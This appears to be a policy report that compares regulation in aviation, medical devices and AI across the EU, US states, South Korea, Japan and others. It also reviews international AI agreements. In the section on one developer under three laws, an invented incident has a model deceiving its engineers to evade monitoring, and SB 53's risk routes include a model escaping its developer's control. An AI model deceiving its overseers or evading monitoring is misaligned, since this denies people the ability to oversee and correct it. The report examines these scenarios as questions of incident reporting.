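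The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national regulators but can't ground a plane, so it relies on its members to impose penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The EU publishes a list of airlines it bans from its airspace.

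The regulator in the manufacturer's home country normally certifies a new aircraft design first. Other regulators then validate that decision, usually by checking selected parts of the work. An agreement between the US and the EU, in force since 2011, lets each side accept much of the other's certification with little or no further review, while allowing a closer look at new or unusual features. This saves a great deal of work, but one regulator's mistake can get past the others.

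That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every detail of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, who remain on the company's payroll, to check on its behalf. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing at first and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

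In 2016 Boeing made its MCAS software much more powerful, letting it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and act at low speeds. Key FAA staff didn't know how much it had changed. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted the certification soon afterwards.

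On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again acted on a false reading, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

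China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the plane and had the best access to Boeing, did not ground it until 13 March.

Indonesian investigators blamed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and also faulted the airline's maintenance and the crew's response. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities concluded that Boeing's documents had never presented MCAS as one complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its own employees who represented the FAA. A congressional inquiry found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had called the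 result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew this and didn't tell the agency. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

Foreign regulators became much less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. EASA insisted on approving the MAX's design changes itself, reviewed other parts of the flight controls and flew its own tests. It cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with extra conditions. Canada also added conditions, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023. EASA said it would also examine future American designs more closely.

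The US–EU agreement survived all this, probably because it had always let each side make its own checks. The FAA's practice of delegating safety work to manufacturers also survived. A 2020 law tightened the agency's control over the company employees who act on its behalf, but in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for new planes.

Recognition can also become a bargaining tool. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to withdraw certification from Canadian-built aircraft because Canada hadn't yet certified several American business jets.

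### Medical devices

Regulators and manufacturers from the EU, the US, Canada, Japan and Australia began working on common medical device rules in 1992, according to doc.surf's *Global Harmonization Task Force*. About 20 years later, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), made up only of regulators, replaced their joint group. Industry has since regained a formal voice. A new industry group met the forum's management committee in March 2025, according to MedTech Europe's *News from Japan* (2025).

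The US Food and Drug Administration's *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)* lists China as a member of the voluntary forum, along with the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Brazil. Switzerland joined in 2025, and *International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF)*, from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, also lists Russia. Members adopt the forum's documents where they see fit and adapt them to local law, so political rivals can take part without trusting each other's inspectors.

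A smaller group does share inspections through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer covers the requirements of the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil. The EU, the UK and Singapore are only observers, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The forum began work on the program in 2012, and the regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016, which was judged a success in a 2017 report.

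The audit covers how a company designs, makes and monitors its devices. It doesn't decide whether a particular device is safe enough to sell, which each country still decides for itself. The members also use the results differently:

- The FDA may accept an audit report in place of a routine inspection. It still inspects firms when it suspects a problem, and checks compliance with its rules on radiation from electronic products itself.
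- Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk class of devices, according to RegDesk, a company that sells regulatory software.
- Brazil's regulator analyses the reports. It wants a plan for fixing minor faults and proof that the firm has already fixed serious ones, according to Qualio's *Your complete guide to the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

A firm that sells in all five countries could at best replace five routine audits with one. The actual saving is smaller, because some regulators would not have inspected every firm and the joint audit takes longer than a national one. The FDA's account doesn't include the number of inspections the program has replaced.

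Manufacturers choose and pay the private auditors, so the five regulators jointly assess the auditors to guard against leniency. Auditors must also report the most serious findings to the regulators within five working days.

An audit of a company's processes can miss a dangerous product. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certification body approved its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

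The forum has also worked on AI. It published common definitions for devices that use machine learning in 2022, and ten principles for developing such devices in January 2025. The principles call for representative data, test data independent of the training data, and monitoring after release, but they don't set a required level of accuracy. Three like-minded regulators, from the United States, Britain and Canada, had published similar principles in 2021, in effect writing a draft that a wider group, including China, could later accept.

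In 2023, the same three countries agreed on principles for devices that change after approval. A manufacturer describes which updates it plans, how it will test them and what results would stop a release. If the regulator approves the plan, updates that stay within it don't need a new application. For example, a program that reads X-rays could learn from scans made by a new machine, provided it still passed the agreed tests.

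### Which parts would work for AI?

Aviation regulators can tell fairly well whether their rules work, because airliners make tens of millions of flights a year and investigators study nearly every fatal crash. Banks have long records of which borrowers failed to repay. The hiring tool is similar in one respect, because it makes thousands of decisions that an auditor can count.

The worst risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to estimate from past records. Suppose developers had released 50 such models and none had helped anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack. If each release carried the same independent risk, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk of nearly 6% per model. In practice the risk changes from model to model, because new models can do things that old ones couldn't. A Basel-style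 number for acceptable risk would therefore rest mostly on laboratory tests and expert judgement, and governments could reasonably disagree about it.

AI also changes too fast for the Basel timetable. The committee finished Basel III in 2017 and does not expect to publish the last scheduled reviews of how members adopted its final rules until 2030. AI developers often replace their leading models within months. But FATF wrote its recommendations in nine months, so governments can move quickly if they agree on broad duties and leave the measurements for later. They could then revise the test methods often without reopening the agreement. Approving planned updates in advance, as device regulators do, would help with products like the hiring tool, but less with a new frontier model, whose developer may not know what it can do until training is over.

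In all three fields, governments largely agree on what counts as harm, such as a plane crash. They agree much less about fairness in AI, and neither peer review nor shared audits could settle that disagreement.

Penalties are another weak point in the analogy. FATF's lists work because thousands of banks have their own reasons to avoid a listed country. Customers might avoid a hiring tool that failed a shared test, since they could buy another. But American companies make most of the strongest models, and a country that shut them out would hurt its own hospitals and businesses. The United States has departed from Basel without being shut out of world finance, and it would probably have even more freedom in AI.

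The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because developers know their models better than any government does and regulators will have to rely on some of the developers' own tests. Boeing's employees knew things about MCAS that the FAA needed to know, and the most dangerous change came after the FAA had formed its view. An AI regulator that delegates testing would need to hear about late changes, and company testers would need a safe way to report bad results to it. At least one other government should keep enough specialists to check the work and refuse a model that its partners have approved. Checking thousands of hiring tools this way would be expensive, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so two or three well-staffed institutes could examine every frontier model.

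## How similar are the AI rules of the countries that might agree?

By December 2026, only two of the eight, the EU and South Korea, had a law in force across their whole territory that imposes safety duties on developers of frontier models. California has such a law too, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, but the US federal government relies on voluntary testing. Japan has an AI law without penalties. The UK, Canada, Singapore and Australia have no general AI law, so they apply older laws to AI and publish voluntary guidance.

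### The EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, though the EU has postponed most of these duties.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They depend mainly on how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model, which is a rough guide to its power. Basic duties on documentation and copyright start at 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. At 10²⁵, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents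 and protect it from attackers. The EU's AI Office can extend these duties to a smaller model if it thinks the risk is similar. The Act sets out these duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties for frontier AI started five months after the EU's, although Korean officials called them a world first, as *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the Act has separate duties for "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI, and that a system can fall under both.

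Under South Korean law, high-impact AI covers sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending. Companies that offer it need a risk management plan, safeguards for users, human oversight and records. They must also try to assess its effect on fundamental rights, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

South Korea's high-performance rules start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists two further criteria: state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report this work to the science ministry. The ministry has issued detailed notices and non-binding guidelines under the Act, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science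 and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

These rules may not cover anyone yet. When the law took effect, the Korean government believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. But CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models released before then, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, above 10²⁶ operations. The ministry may have used different estimates, since developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, or it may have decided that these models didn't meet the other criteria.

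*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, accuses the ministry of narrowing the law to cover as few companies as possible. For example, the ministry could have added to the list of high-impact uses but chose not to. The penalties support this criticism, since the highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

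### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only three routes to such a disaster:

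- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

When developers release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

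California doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way to use the companies' expertise while gathering evidence for later laws. That is sensible for a first law, but a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by committing to less.

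New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires nearly the same frameworks and reports as California's law, though the law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that they are identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York also allows only 72 hours for most incident reports, raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, and charges developers for the cost of the office that oversees them.

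Illinois uses the same template but also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation, but dropped it before their laws were final.

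### Washington's voluntary testing

In May 2026 CAISI, the federal testing centre now called CAISSI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing its total to five. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the centre test models before and after release. The tests focus on national security, can take place in classified settings, and include versions of the models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testing those versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

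On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which added a second voluntary scheme. The order requires officials to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or permit.

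An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it over concerns about stifling innovation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm also questions how voluntary the scheme will be in practice, because officials could use the review period to win concessions from developers.

The details of the White House framework for testing AI models are secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how similar it is to other countries' rules, and those countries can hardly align their rules with it. Officials finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) described it as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner could not establish which models it covers or whether it stops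 developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Countries that rely on existing laws

Japan's AI promotion law has been fully in force since September 2025. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI measures, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies responsible. The law contains no fines, but officials hope companies will follow guidance anyway, and in Japan many probably will.

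In the UK, each regulator applies existing law in its own field, guided by the government's five principles from 2023. The data protection regulator, for example, can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data, whether or not it used AI. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

Canada's federal AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary code on generative AI, and some provinces have narrower rules. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants.

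Singapore has written detailed voluntary frameworks, including AI Verify, and passed narrow laws on problems such as deepfakes of election candidates. Australia's government proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 but left them out of its National AI Plan in December 2025, relying instead on existing laws and a new safety institute.

The table compares only duties specific to frontier models. In the EU row, "code" marks commitments for companies that have signed the code of practice.

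| Place | Who must comply | Must they publish a safety framework? | Must outsiders test? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models at 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk (code) | Yes, with exceptions (code) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
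| US federal government | Nobody; developers of covered models may take part | No | No | None | Nobody | None |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Yes | No, but they must disclose whether outsiders took part | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
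| Illinois (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes | Independent audit from 2028 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | Developers of models at 10²⁶ operations that meet other criteria | No, but they report to the ministry | No | None in the Act | Science ministry | About $20,000 |
| Japan | All AI companies, with a general duty to cooperate | No | No | None | Nobody; the government can advise | None |
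| UK, Canada, Singapore, Australia | Nobody | No | No | None | Nobody | None |

### One developer under three laws

Suppose an American company called Alder has trained a state-of-the-art model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Alder earns $2 billion a year, has signed the EU's code, and has no office in Europe or Korea. It wants to sell the model in both places and in California.

All three laws probably cover the model. California's does because of the model's size and Alder's revenue, and the EU's does because the model is at 30 times its threshold. Korea's does if the ministry accepts that the model could broadly affect fundamental rights. If Alder had trained the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only the EU's safety duties would apply.

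Alder could write one framework for all three governments, because each wants to know how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and who is responsible. Alder would publish the framework in California, with trade secrets removed, and give the EU's AI Office the full version. It could reuse most of the text in its report to the Korean ministry.

The EU's code also covers risks that California's law leaves out, such as large-scale manipulation of the public. If Alder included its promises about manipulation in the Californian framework, the state's attorney general might have a reason to sue if it broke them. A careful lawyer would therefore put them in a separate European annex. Alder would then have one main document and an annex, which is still much better than three unrelated documents.

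Alder could also use one test under all three sets of rules. Suppose it hires an outside laboratory to find out whether the model helps people without specialist training to plan a biological attack. The result would go in the European risk assessment, the Californian summary and the Korean report. Using an outside laboratory also helps Alder meet the code's commitment to external evaluation, while California only requires Alder to disclose the laboratory's role. A test of whether the model manipulates voters would be useful under the European rules, but SB 53 wouldn't require it.

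Incident reports are harder to combine, because the laws disagree about what an incident is. Three invented cases show the problem:

- Thieves copy the model's weights, but nobody gets hurt. The EU's code treats this as a serious security breach and gives Alder five days to report it. California counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so Alder has nothing to report there.
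- A criminal uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. Alder has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure in the EU, and ten days to report a death. In California the case probably falls short, because the harm is far below 50 casualties and the model was under its user's control.
- The model deceives Alder's engineers to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely, but they catch it in time. California requires a report within 15 days. The EU's definition of a serious incident depends on actual harm, so this case probably doesn't meet it.

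CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover a broader set of harms than any American state's. That is true overall, but California's rule is broader in the third case, which matters a great deal for frontier safety. Alder could report every incident to every government on one form by the earliest deadline. A common definition would be better, because officials who receive many reports they didn't ask for may miss the important ones.

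The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. California requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's duties mostly depend on a company putting its model on the European market. If Alder built a stronger model and let only its own researchers use it, it could have to report to California but not to the EU.

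No shared document would exempt Alder from local formalities. It would need a legal representative in the EU and another in Korea, where the foreign companies that must appoint one include those with worldwide revenue of at least $662 million. It would also need to give its Korean customers notices in Korean.

The three laws differ far more in their penalties than in the paperwork they require. The EU could fine Alder up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. California could seek $1 million for one violation, or 0.05%, and Korea could fine it about $20,000, or 0.001%. If the laws conflicted, Alder would have a strong financial reason to satisfy the EU first. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard among the three American states. If they do the same internationally, companies' practices may converge before the laws do.

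### Differences a crosswalk can bridge

Many of the differences between these laws are only in wording. California has a "frontier AI framework", the EU's code has a "safety and security framework", and Korea has a risk management plan. The EU's "high-risk" uses overlap heavily with Korea's "high-impact" ones. A table could match these terms, and lawyers could note where they don't fully match.

The laws resemble each other partly because the same people worked on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write both the code and the report that shaped SB 53. CSIS adds that the same few companies lobbied on all the rules, and that the measures everyone accepts are a minimum. These measures are real common ground, but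 they are also what the companies were willing to accept.

California and New York require developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, so a good international test for frontier models could spread there without a new law. The requirement is weak, however, because developers needn't adopt any particular standard.

Both states can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. This form of equivalence covers only American federal rules, so neither law lets officials accept a report written for the EU in the same way, even one with more detail and an earlier deadline. Legislators could allow this with a short amendment.

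### Differences of substance

A crosswalk can't make a voluntary duty compulsory. Alder could legally refuse to let the federal government test its model, but it could face a large fine for ignoring the EU's duty to evaluate the model. A mutual recognition agreement would have to deal with this difference, because a government that accepts foreign tests wants to know that someone will carry them out.

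Still, whether a rule is compulsory is a poor guide to how much pressure a company feels to follow it. Korea's duties are compulsory, but even the maximum fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. Five leading developers have agreed to the US government's voluntary testing, and they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with a government that buys their products and can restrict their exports.

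The countries also differ in whether one law covers AI in every industry. The EU and Korea each have a general law, so the vendor of the hiring tool can look up its main AI duties in one place. In the UK the same vendor has to consider equality law, data protection law and the guidance of several regulators. An EU official who wanted to agree on a test for hiring tools could deal with one ministry in Seoul but might have to deal with three or four agencies in London. That makes agreement slower, though specialist regulators may know more about hiring than a general AI office does.

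The countries differ most deeply on what the rules are for. The EU wants to protect fundamental rights as well as public safety, and Korea also asks companies to consider rights. Federal policy in the United States has moved the other way. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also called for more testing of national security risks, and CAISI then expanded that testing.

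These aims overlap on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, since no government wants a model that helps terrorists. They overlap much less on bias and manipulation. If the EU and the US tried to write a shared test for manipulation, American officials might suspect that the Europeans wanted to police speech, and no federal rule would require the result. The contrast is limited, though, because American cities and states regulate discrimination by AI, and security is a serious concern in the EU's code.

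### Who could sign an agreement?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois expect similar things from frontier developers: a written framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and incident reports. Korea also belongs in this group on paper, but its threshold and fines make it a weak member. The UK, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Australia resemble each other in relying on guidance and existing laws, and most of them have a safety institute that could help run shared tests.

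It is misleading to call the eight similar as a group. They disagree on whether safety duties should be compulsory, whether outsiders must test a model, and how much a developer should pay for breaking the rules. They differ even more on ethics, where the EU has detailed legal duties on the way and several of the others have only general principles.

The American rules most like the EU's are state laws, but the Constitution lets only the federal government make treaties. The federal government has no matching law, and in December 2025 it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU's closest American partner on frontier safety could therefore be California, whose law the federal government is trying to weaken.

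## What have governments already agreed on safety, security, ethics and assurance?

Governments have signed many AI agreements since 2019, but almost none impose legal obligations yet. They have made the most progress on security, where a British code of practice became a European standard in about a year. In assurance, a firm can already be certified for how it manages AI, but not for how well its AI performs. The safety agreements contain some specific promises but no common test or threshold. On ethics, governments have agreed on common wording but left each country to decide how to measure results.

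| Agreement | Date | Parties | Main commitment | Does it bind? | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | More than 40 governments, including all eight | Promote fair, transparent, secure and accountable AI | No | OECD reviews of national policies |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open since September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, once in force | None yet |
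| Guidelines for secure AI system development | November 2023 | Cyber security agencies from 18 countries | Advice to developers | No | Nobody collects it |
| European AI security standard (EN 304 223) | December 2025 | ETSI and Europe's national standards bodies | Baseline security requirements | Only through a law or contract | No public count of users |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | The G7 and the EU, for developers to follow | 11 actions on managing risk | No | 20 organisations reported in the first round |
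| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | No | 12 had done so by March 2025 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Calls for mandatory testing and common standards | No | Too early |
| UK–Canada partnership | October 2026 | The two governments | Develop security standards that work together | No legal duties announced | Too early |
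| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models | No | Too early |
| UK–Norway statement | November 2026 | The two governments | Explore cooperation on testing and standards | Expressly not | Too early |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | Developers, though accounts differ on whether they signed | Ten principles for human-centred AI | No known legal force | Too early |
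| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | National standards bodies | Run an organised system for managing AI | Only through a law or contract | Certificates from outside auditors |

### Ethics

The OECD principles are a recommendation, which governments endorse but are not legally bound to follow. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Few governments would object to these aims, which helps explain why all eight endorsed them.

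The most useful by-product is a definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe's convention repeats the OECD's definition almost word for word, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. A company can therefore expect roughly the same answer in many countries on whether its product counts as AI.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its convention would be the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, but not South Korea, Singapore or Australia. Only the EU had ratified it, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

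The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members such as Norway, Switzerland and the UK. The treaty also has a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four more countries had ratified it on 5 December 2026, it wouldn't have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

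Once it does, governments will have a lot of discretion. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what companies there already have to do. Norway has chosen to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The UK could probably rely on its existing equality and data protection laws, because the convention accepts measures that aren't specific to AI. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova connects the treatment of public bodies and companies to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe.

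The exemptions are wide:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Parties needn't apply it to AI activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Research on systems that aren't yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

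Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security exemption a blanket one that applies to any type of body doing national security work. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who considers the convention's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubts that anyone can enforce them effectively. The criticism seems fair, because human rights law already covers security agencies and the convention adds nothing where a government invokes the exemption. The US government's tests of frontier models, which focus on national security, could fall entirely outside the convention even if the United States ratified it.

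Countries can agree to require fairness without agreeing on what it means. The convention requires respect for equality and for the ban on discrimination, as international and domestic law define them, so each party can keep its own definition. In the earlier example, the hiring tool selected 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, including every suitable applicant. One country could require such a tool to have an impact ratio of at least 0.80, while another could require it to pass every suitable applicant and nobody else.

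The vendor could satisfy the first country's rule by passing six more women, all unsuitable, which would raise the women's selection rate to 24% against 30% for men. It could instead reject eight suitable men. Either change would break the second country's rule. Even if both governments ratified the convention, enforced their rules honestly and reported that they protect fairness, the vendor couldn't sell the same version in both countries.

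Stricter wording might force governments to act, but someone would still have to choose how to measure fairness. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has called for stronger regulation and warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge". A common reporting format could help make discrimination more visible. If every audit published both the impact ratio and the error rates, people could at least see which kind of fairness a country had chosen.

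Developers have also made ethical promises. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the confidential discussions, launched the resulting principles on 4 December. The principles call for human accountability, a fair sharing of AI's benefits and "prudence at the frontier", according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation doesn't intend them to prescribe a regulatory system.

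It is unclear whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" several of the same companies, and the Ditchley Foundation's announcement lists participants but no signatories. In any case, an auditor couldn't do much with the principles, because without a test no one can show that a company has broken a promise to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design".

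### Security

In November 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies published guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from 16 other countries, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. France, Germany and several other EU members took part, but the EU itself did not. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They are voluntary, and nobody checks whether developers follow them.

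Britain then turned this kind of advice into a code. The government asked for comments on a draft in May 2024 and published the final version, with 13 principles, in January 2025. It offered the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and public agencies from more than 60 countries. ETSI published a technical specification based on it that April. After a vote by national standards bodies, the specification became a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. Europe's national standards bodies must adopt such a standard as their own and withdraw any that conflict with it.

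Some of its requirements are specific enough to check. Developers who share parts of a model should publish a cryptographic hash for each part, which is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the file. A hospital that buys the model can calculate the hash of its own copy and check that it matches the published one. The standard also asks developers to treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, which partly answers the question of how long a certificate should stay valid.

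Other requirements in EN 304 223 leave more to judgement. Developers must test their systems for security before release, but the standard doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks. ETSI also didn't write it as a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a company that follows it doesn't get the presumption of conformity.

ETSI had done this before. In 2018 Britain published a voluntary security code for internet-connected household devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, and by 2020 ETSI had turned it into a European standard. Singapore built a labelling scheme on that standard, then signed recognition agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea that made it easier for a manufacturer with one partner's label to get the other's. Britain later made three of the code's requirements compulsory, including a ban on universal default passwords.

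AI security could follow the same path, though it will be harder because researchers keep finding new ways to attack AI models, whereas a default password is easy to check for. Still, Britain succeeded partly because it gave the committee a finished text to work from, and any government could do the same.

Britain is now trying to widen the group. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, commits the two governments to work on interoperable security standards "to enable recognition" and to choose areas for future international standards. They will also share information, including through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the US, Australia and New Zealand, and explore coordinated evaluations. The mention of recognition is encouraging because most AI partnerships only exchange good practice, but the announcement doesn't specify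 any standard, product or date.

The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, is looser. Ministers promised to "explore" cooperation in several areas, including computing infrastructure, defence, security testing and international standards. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and all the work depends on available resources. Its main practical value for standards may be regular contact between Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart.

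### Safety

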